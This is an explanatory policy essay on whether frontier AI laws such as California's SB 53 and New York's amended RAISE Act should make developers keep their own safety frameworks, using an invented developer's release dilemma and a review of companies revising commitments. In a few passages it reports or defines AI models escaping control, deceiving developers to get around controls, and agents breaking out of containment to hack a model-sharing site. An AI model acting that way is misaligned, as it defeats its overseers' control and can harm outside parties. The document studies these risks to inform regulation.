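# Transparency or Enforceable Duties: Should Frontier AI Law Make Developers Keep Their Own Safety Commitments?

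## What do AI developers promise, and what can a law do with a promise?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it tests them for catastrophic dangers and what it will do if it finds one. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require them, and the European Union has overlapping rules. People still disagree about what, if anything, the law should require beyond publication. A legislature can require companies only to publish a framework, require them to follow what they published, or forbid the release of a model that is too dangerous, even if the company's own framework allows it.

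### Frontier models and catastrophic harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers needed a measurable threshold, and most American ones chose the amount of computation used in training. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The law's heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine regimes by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Computation is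 only a rough proxy for danger, and when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, one of his reasons was that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

The harms at issue are rare and very large. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.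 New York's original bill used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries.

### What a safety framework contains

By December 2025, twelve companies had each published a safety policy for frontier AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023.

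A typical framework starts from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection or a halt. Nine of the twelve had them, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do without the model, and OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a similar threshold, with an undergraduate science degree as the example of a basic background.

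Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, whose scores serve as a proxy for the dangerous ability. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached the threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. The company therefore looks for further evidence from outside evaluators and from red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to draw dangerous behavior out of the model. It then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment", and it has sometimes treated a model as having reached the threshold because it could not show that the model was below it. If a law referred to such thresholds, a court deciding whether a model had crossed one would have to review this kind of judgment, because no single score settles the question.

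Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. For biological weapons, Anthropic lists classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), limits on who may use the model without classifiers, payments to people who report ways around them, and security for the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run it without the classifiers.

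Finally, a framework may set conditions for holding a model back. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve documents and for halting development in eight. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that bring the risk down far enough. Some of these promises depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Anthropic plans to keep its present biological safeguards whatever others do, but for its most capable future models it commits to a delay only when it has a clear lead or when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has the risk contained. It argues that if one careful developer stops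 while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

A company may also have more than one such document. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California and the European Union, and it keeps a separate voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which can go further than the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, published in December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. A legal duty to follow "the framework" may therefore cover only the compliance document and not the company's better-known voluntary policy.

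Developers' safety frameworks grew out of voluntary pledges. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and protect the model weights. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks, to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The text sets no penalty for breaking these promises, and it lets signatories change their approach as long as they explain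 the change publicly.

### An invented case

The differences between the laws are easiest to see when each is applied to the same facts. The companies here are fictional, and each law is treated as in force when it is applied.

Larkfield, an AI developer in San Francisco, had $4 billion in revenue last year and sells its models in New York, Illinois and the European Union. Training its newest model, Lark 5, took 3 × 10^26 operations and cost $400 million in computing. Larkfield has a single safety framework, which it publishes on its website to meet California's requirement. A model passes the framework's biological threshold if it gives a person with basic scientific training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, beyond what that person could manage without the model. Larkfield promises not to release a model past this threshold until it has tighter security for the weights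 and a filter that expert testers can get around in no more than 1 of 100 attempts. The framework makes no exception for what competitors do. The chief executive can amend it without asking anyone outside the company.

Larkfield gets the test results on March 1. Novices with Lark 5 did far better on harmless stand-in tasks than novices without it, and Larkfield's scientists conclude in writing that the model has crossed the threshold. The weight security is ready, but the engineers need ten more weeks to work on the filter, which testers got around in 14 of 100 attempts. Corrigan, a rival of about the same size, has announced that it will release a model of similar ability on March 15, and Larkfield does not know how good Corrigan's safeguards are. At Larkfield, 300 engineers use Lark 5 every day, but nobody outside the company has used it. Nobody has come to harm, nobody has stolen the weights,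 and the model has not deceived its developers.

Larkfield has four choices. It can wait until mid-May. It can release Lark 5 on March 15 and admit that the filter fell short. It can release the model that day and claim that the filter works. Or it can amend the framework so that the filter no longer has to be ready, and then release the model.

OpenAI has come near this situation. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and on September 1 it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold.

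### Kinds of legal duty, from weak to strong

A law can treat Larkfield's promise in at least seven ways, listed here by how much freedom they leave Larkfield, from most to least.

The mildest option is a duty to publish. Larkfield must post its framework and, with each new model, a report on what it tested and found. It may still release Lark 5 on March 15, provided the report discloses that the filter failed. Any pressure to wait must come from people who read the report, such as customers, investors, journalists and the company's own staff. Publication also gives lawmakers information they can use. The California Legislature found that, before SB 53, not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

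A ban on misleading statements would prohibit Larkfield from claiming that the filter works, but the company could still lawfully release a dangerous model if it was honest about it. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith.

A duty to follow one's own framework changes the answer for March 15. Larkfield promised to wait for the filter, so releasing without it is a violation, even if its report is candid. But Larkfield can amend its framework on March 14 unless the law also restricts amendments. The duty also treats competitors unequally, because Corrigan may release without a filter if it never promised to wait for one. And it gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises.

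One statute can require transparency and also enforce commitments, though debates about AI law often treat these as alternatives. SB 53, whose official name begins with the word "Transparency", also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can evaluate and the state can enforce. The duties to publish and to comply also depend on each other. Without a published text, nobody outside Larkfield would know that it had promised to wait for the filter.

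With a minimum standard, the state or a body it trusts decides what the safeguards must achieve. If the rule is that a model with Lark 5's abilities needs a filter that stops 99 of 100 attacks, Larkfield gains nothing by amending its framework, and Corrigan has to meet the same figure. But someone has to choose that figure, and the tests in this field change every few months. California's lawmakers did not set such a standard. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 did "not prescribe any particular standards for these plans" and required developers only to explain whether and how they managed the risks.

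A release prohibition bans a model because of the danger it poses, whether or not the developer followed its framework. New York's original bill forbade the deployment of a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that SB 53 has no such standard. Larkfield could have followed its framework fully and still have broken such a law, if the framework was too lax. It is harder to say whether a release on March 15 would be unreasonable. The failed filter counts heavily against Larkfield, but its lawyers would reply that Corrigan's model will offer the same help to the same people on the same day, so Lark 5 adds little danger.

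Under every duty so far, Larkfield is the first to judge its own compliance, and the state learns of a breach later, if at all. Outside checks let someone else see the facts. Illinois requires third-party audits, and the European code calls for outside evaluators in many cases. An assessor with access to Larkfield's files in March would see both the written conclusion about the threshold and the 14 successful attacks. How much this restrains the company depends on what the assessor checks and has the power to do. An audit against Larkfield's own framework leaves the framework's weaknesses in place, and an assessor who can only write a report cannot stop a release. Outside checks are therefore more an addition that can strengthen any of these duties than a separate level of duty.

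The strictest option is approval, under which Larkfield may not release Lark 5 until a public authority agrees. According to CSIS, OpenAI argued in 2023 for licensing the most powerful models. A power to block is milder, because the release goes ahead unless the government steps in. Anthropic called for such a power in June 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. When the authority is slow or unsure, a power to block lets Larkfield release Lark 5 on March 15, whereas an approval rule makes it wait. If the authority needs until July to decide, Larkfield can't release the model before then, even though its filter was ready in May.

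## Does a transparency law already make a developer keep its word?

In California, large frontier developers have had to follow their own safety frameworks since SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act adds the same duty a year later. But developers choose what to promise and can change the promise at any time, and the fines are small compared with the biggest companies' revenue.

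### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an online archive of AI laws, shows that the act also covers smaller companies that have trained a frontier model or begun training one. These companies must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Only large developers need a framework. The penalties section also covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller developer that ignores its duties.

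Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million late in the process, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the bill's last hearing. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to using company size at all, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too and giving the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

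A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. It must explain how the company sets capability thresholds and tests models against them, what safeguards follow from the results, how the company reviews the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it involves outside assessors. The framework must also cover security for unreleased weights, the response to incidents, and risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The remaining subjects are the use of national, international and industry standards, the internal governance that puts the framework into practice, and how the company updates the document.

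A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new or substantially modified model. In the report, a large developer summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfill its framework. It can put this in a system card, the technical document that developers already publish with new models. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or the public, as long as it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

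The public sees much less about models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of the weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. The only event a developer must report before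 anyone is harmed is a model deceiving the developer to get around controls, and only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the state said that this did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

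The ban on misleading statements also covers what developers say about how they manage catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. The law makes an exception for a false statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a false claim but had test results that contradicted it would have trouble using the exception.

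### The duty to comply

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The penalty section lists four kinds of violation: failing to publish or send in a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. All four carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

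The duty to comply with the framework is easy to miss. The digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says that developers must write, implement and publish a framework, but leaves out "comply with". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, from January 2026, scored the act against ten principles and concluded that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". The analysis is right that SB 53 has no mandatory audits or release prohibition, but its conclusion overlooks the fine for a company that doesn't carry out its stated intentions. Anthropic, which has to obey the law, read it differently. Its letter of support, printed by the Assembly committee, listed accountability for framework commitments, backed by monetary penalties, among the bill's requirements. The company argued that without the bill, competition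 could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

The duty to comply also helps employees who report a breach. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI policy. They pointed out that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and many whistleblower protections cover only reports of illegal conduct. Under SB 53 such a release is illegal. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protections,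 so they don't cover an outside expert hired to attack a company's filters.

### How much a developer has to promise

In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group called SB 53 a good first step on transparency and accepted that the act holds companies to their own commitments. But it opposed Congress copying the act for the whole country, arguing that it lacks verification, standards, a way to keep the law up to date, and an emergency response.

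On standards, the group argued that nothing stops a big AI company from publishing a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing" because it considers the risks unimportant. The bill partly addresses this by defining a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page announcing that the company does nothing contains no such protocols, so the attorney general could argue that the company has failed to publish a compliant document. However, the Assembly committee understood the bill as calling for developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks, which suggests that "we don't" might be an acceptable answer on at least some points. A company could also satisfy the definition with a few weak protocols. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future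 of Privacy Forum, that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test.

What the attorney general can enforce therefore depends on the wording of each framework. Larkfield, the invented developer, promised that no more than 1 attack in 100 would succeed. In testing, 14 in 100 did, so a court could find a breach from the test log alone. If Larkfield had promised only "safeguards that it considers appropriate to the risk", the attorney general would have to show that the company did not really consider the failed filter appropriate.

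Americans for Responsible Innovation also wrote that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even after the company has found one in a model that people are already using. This is true of the act by itself. But if a company promises in its framework to restrict or withdraw a model in that situation, the act legally requires it to keep that promise, so Californians' protection depends on what each company chose to write.

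### Changing the promise

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not require the developer to announce the change beforehand, wait before acting on it, or get anyone's approval. It also sets no standard for the justification and does not bar the developer from weakening its safeguards.

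Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that a company could quickly discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". The law's text allows this, and even lets the company publish the update up to 30 days after making the change. Customers could therefore be using a new model for weeks before the public learns that the company had lowered its requirements.

A company's power to change its framework has limits. A change can't undo a breach that has already happened. The justification for a change has to be honest, since the ban on misleading statements covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how the company revisits and updates it, and the company has to comply with that part too. If a framework says that only the board can weaken a safeguard, or that the company will give 60 days' public notice, a chief executive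 who skips that step has broken the law. A company can therefore use SB 53 to make its promises hard to abandon. But the act doesn't require a strict amendment procedure, and Larkfield's framework lets the chief executive change it alone.

The act's text also leaves unclear whether a change to a framework takes effect when the developer adopts it or only when the developer publishes it, up to 30 days later. Suppose a developer adopts a weaker framework on Monday, releases a model under it on Tuesday and publishes the change three weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the old framework still bound the company on Tuesday, because it was the only one published and the act treats writing, publishing and complying as a single duty. The company would reply that a 30-day period for publishing a change makes sense only if the change can take effect first. The company's reading seems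 more natural.

### Finding a breach and acting on it

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. Cities and counties can't add their own rules, because the act overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports and may pass incident reports on to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the act gives it no power to inspect developers or give them orders. The penalty section doesn't mention injunctions, the court orders that could block a release. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for them.

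The attorney general has to learn of a breach before suing over it. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions, and so to reach only fairly egregious cases. The bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement in September 2025 to meet opponents' concerns. Developers must also describe what they did under their frameworks in transparency reports, which outsiders can compare with the frameworks, and the state can learn something about internal use from the confidential summaries. But the developer writes all of these documents, and nobody routinely checks them against its files.

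In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. They defend this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which rules would work. On the enacted text, California has so far relied on trusting companies much more than it has provided for verification. Even as supporters of the approach, Ziosi and colleagues write that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

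The group's complaint about updating the law applies mostly to Congress. It acknowledged that California's Legislature is active enough to amend the act when necessary, whereas changing a federal statute can take years. Its complaint about emergencies also applies to California. If an incident report showed that a catastrophe was imminent, SB 53 would let officials share the report, but they would need some other law to make the developer act.

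### What the penalty amounts to

In November 2026 The Next Web reported that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or about $75,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in a little over 13 minutes. An earlier version of SB 53 had a top penalty of $10 million, which is about two and a quarter hours of OpenAI's revenue.

It is more useful for a company deciding whether to break a promise to compare the fine with what it would gain from the breach. Larkfield had $4 billion in revenue last year, or about $670 million every two months. If releasing Lark 5 on March 15 instead of in mid-May raises sales over those two months by only 1 percent, Larkfield takes in an extra $6.7 million. A rise of just 0.15 percent would cover a $1 million fine. These figures are revenue, not profit, but the gain from a 1 percent rise is almost seven times the fine.

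The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told the Assembly committee that the same $1 million fine was excessive for "a possible paperwork error", and they asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Their complaint makes more sense for a company that has only just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, which would take about 17 hours to bring in $1 million. But $1 million is the maximum, and the penalty must reflect the severity of the violation, so a court could impose far less for a late form. A fixed maximum also matters less to a company as it grows. SB 1047 would have avoided this by tying its largest fines to the cost of the computing used in training, at up to 10 percent for a first offense. That would be $40 million for Lark 5, though SB 1047 reserved such fines for models that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public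 safety.

The comparison with revenue leaves out several things, including the number of violations. The act doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a release without the promised filter might be one violation or a new one every day until the filter is ready. For Larkfield, daily violations would add up to about $60 million over two months. A company that broke its framework and then lied about it would have committed at least two violations.

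Damage to its reputation may cost a developer more than the fine. Banks, hospitals and governments buy these models, and some would hesitate after a court found that the seller had broken its own safety policy. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so people harmed by the model could also sue, and a proven breach might help their claims. Many companies obey laws with small fines because their lawyers and directors do not want to approve something illegal. These deterrents have no price to compare with the 13 minutes, and they work only if someone discovers the breach.

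### New York's amended RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendments removed a release prohibition and an annual audit requirement, and replaced most of the original text with that of California's SB 53. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, found that the definitions and framework requirements closely follow SB 53.

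The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, also punishes a developer for breaking its own framework. It uses the same words, "comply with", and lists failure to comply among the grounds for a penalty. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a summary by another law firm, can also mislead readers, because it includes the duty to comply but describes the penalties as applying to missing reports and inaccurate information. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million, or about 40 minutes of OpenAI's revenue, for each later one.

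| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Must follow own framework | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing a change to the framework | Within 30 days, with a justification | Within 30 days, with a justification |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred |
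| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can that office write rules? | Only on accepting equivalent federal incident reporting | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Special whistleblower protections | Yes | No |

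The most important difference is the new AI office. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York and, DWT notes, has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. Large developers must register with the office, name their main owners and pay a share of its costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration, but the registration covers the company's identity and contacts, not the safety of its models.

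The office could make breaches easier to find, for example by requiring developers to report how they met each commitment in their frameworks. New York's wording gives this some support, because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Gluck thinks "handles" may be a modest signal that lawmakers expect real operations and not just a general outline. The office is less likely to be able to dictate how good a filter must be. The additional powers that the act spells out concern reporting and publication, and a developer would argue that requiring a minimum safeguard goes beyond implementing a law that lets each company write its own framework.

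New York also gives developers less room on some smaller points. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its summaries of internal risk less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to inform the state. But the amendments dropped the original act's whistleblower section, so New York does less to protect the employees most likely to know about a breach, even though its regulator is better equipped.

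### Larkfield's four choices

Larkfield is a large frontier developer in both states, and both laws treat its framework nearly the same way. If it waits until mid-May for the filter, it complies with both. It doesn't have to tell the public in March that Lark 5 has crossed the biological threshold, because a transparency report is due only on release. It also has no critical safety incident to report, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developers. If Larkfield has assessed the catastrophic risk from its 300 engineers' use of Lark 5, it must send each state a confidential summary of that assessment.

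If Larkfield releases the model on March 15 and admits that the filter fell short, it breaks its framework and therefore both laws. The case would be easy to prove from Larkfield's own report. The company could owe up to $1 million in each state, or more if a court counts each day as a separate violation. But neither attorney general has to sue, and neither act provides for a court order to take Lark 5 off the market. The penalty section of New York's bill contains only fines, although Gluck lists injunctions among the state's remedies.

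If Larkfield also claims that the filter works, it commits a second violation. It could hardly call the claim a reasonable mistake when its own testers got around the filter in 14 of 100 attempts. If both states treat the broken promise and the false claim separately, the maximum penalties total $2 million in California and, if the second counts as a later violation, $4 million in New York. This is also the hardest breach to discover, because the published report would look as if the company had kept its word. Someone inside would probably have to come forward. SB 53 gives members of Larkfield's safety team special protections for doing so in California, but the amended RAISE Act offers no equivalent.

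Larkfield's remaining choice is to rewrite the framework. On March 14 the chief executive deletes the promise to wait for the filter, and on March 15 Larkfield releases Lark 5. It has until April 13 to publish the new framework with a justification, which might be that Corrigan was about to offer the same capabilities anyway. It would probably publish at once, because its transparency report is due on March 15 and readers would compare the report with the framework on its website. Larkfield has broken neither law, unless a court decides that the old framework binds the company until the new one is public. It would have broken both if it had released the model first and changed the framework a day later. Larkfield can put the promise back in May, when the filter is ready, as long as it publishes and justifies that change too.

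## Have developers kept their published commitments?

The record since 2023 shows few clear breaches by the leading AI developers. They have more often rewritten important promises before they became hard to keep, and some companies never promised much.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks. This duty covers a broken promise, such as Larkfield releasing Lark 5 without the filter it had promised, but not a promise that Larkfield deletes before the release or one that its rival Corrigan never made.

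### How companies score

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models and whether it offered rewards for finding flaws. They then searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and news reports. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

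Companies scored especially badly on protecting model weights. The average was 17 percent, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence of protection, but the company may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its defenses. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, some of the 16 also mostly don't develop models, so this commitment hardly suited them. The 53 percent therefore measures how much the public could see. The companies may have kept considerably more of their promises than that, but about a year and a half after the first ones signed, outsiders still couldn't tell whether they had.

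The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, including its safety framework.

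| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The experts graded companies on what the experts themselves considered good practice, not on what each company had promised, so a developer could keep every promise and still get a D. Some of the experts, including Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode, also campaign for AI regulation. Other reviewers might have graded more generously.

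The index is most useful for showing which commitments companies never made. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework. xAI had one, but the institute found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". A duty to comply would do little here, because a court can't enforce a procedure that the framework doesn't contain. Z.ai had promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai, but it had not published one, and breaking that promise carried no penalty.

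### Promises that companies rewrote

OpenAI previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported. On April 15, 2025, it replaced that simple limit with two thresholds, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may release a model that has reached the High threshold once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical threshold must also have such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. The change gave OpenAI more discretion and made a breach harder for an outsider to prove.

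The same revision introduced the clause on rivals' releases. OpenAI reasoned that a competitor's unprotected model could increase the danger to everyone so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. News coverage often left out the clause's conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a model without comparable safeguards. It must also find that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit that it is lowering them, and still protect its model better than the rival does. If Larkfield's framework had included the same clause, Larkfield could not have used Corrigan as an excuse on March 14, because it didn't know how good Corrigan's safeguards were.

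OpenAI also narrowed the dangers the framework covers. It removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, because it thought the problem needed society-wide solutions and did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear weapons and self-replicating models into a category for further research, where no fixed threshold prevents a release.

Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause development in 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. Under that policy, Anthropic had to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it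 recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its most capable models, but only in situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new version. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and cited the research organization RAND, which had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. One executive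 told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken commitment, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless. But Anthropic had always called the policy a living document. It also wrote in July 2026 that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals carried on. By that account, Anthropic weakened the promise before it ever required a pause.

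That distinction matters in court, but it is less reassuring to anyone who had counted on the pause. Anthropic reported that it had put its current biological safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that it might not be able to do the same at higher levels of capability. In other words, it kept the promise while that was affordable and rewrote it when it expected the cost to rise. A voluntary commitment with this history is good evidence of how a company behaves in ordinary times, but much weaker evidence of what it will do when stopping would be very expensive.

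The new policy also added duties. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside reviewers examine in some circumstances. It also hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It must publish any change to the policy by the day the change takes effect, whereas SB 53 allows 30 days.

An earlier revision by Anthropic is closer to what Larkfield's chief executive might do on March 14. In May 2025, Anthropic was about to apply its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of safeguards, to its models for the first time. On May 14, it removed the requirement that the standard protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main biological danger came from many users getting around a model's filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected the risk.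 This may well be right, but because the change came in the same month as the standard's first use, outsiders can't know whether Anthropic would have met the original version.

Google DeepMind has made its Frontier Safety Framework stricter in some ways and looser in others. When it published version 2.0 in February 2025, the company said that an open and iterative approach would help companies and governments establish common standards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3 followed in September 2025 with a more detailed risk assessment process. In April 2026 the company added a set of earlier warning levels to spot less extreme risks sooner, as it explained in an update to its September announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to a summary of the changes, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April revision also raised the security standard for models that people could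 misuse, to cover insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. These changes make the framework stricter.

The Future of Life Institute nevertheless lists Google DeepMind with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as companies that have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own as their models approach dangerous limits. The institute also could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Google DeepMind now looks for danger earlier and guards its models better, but it is less clear that finding a danger would stop a release.

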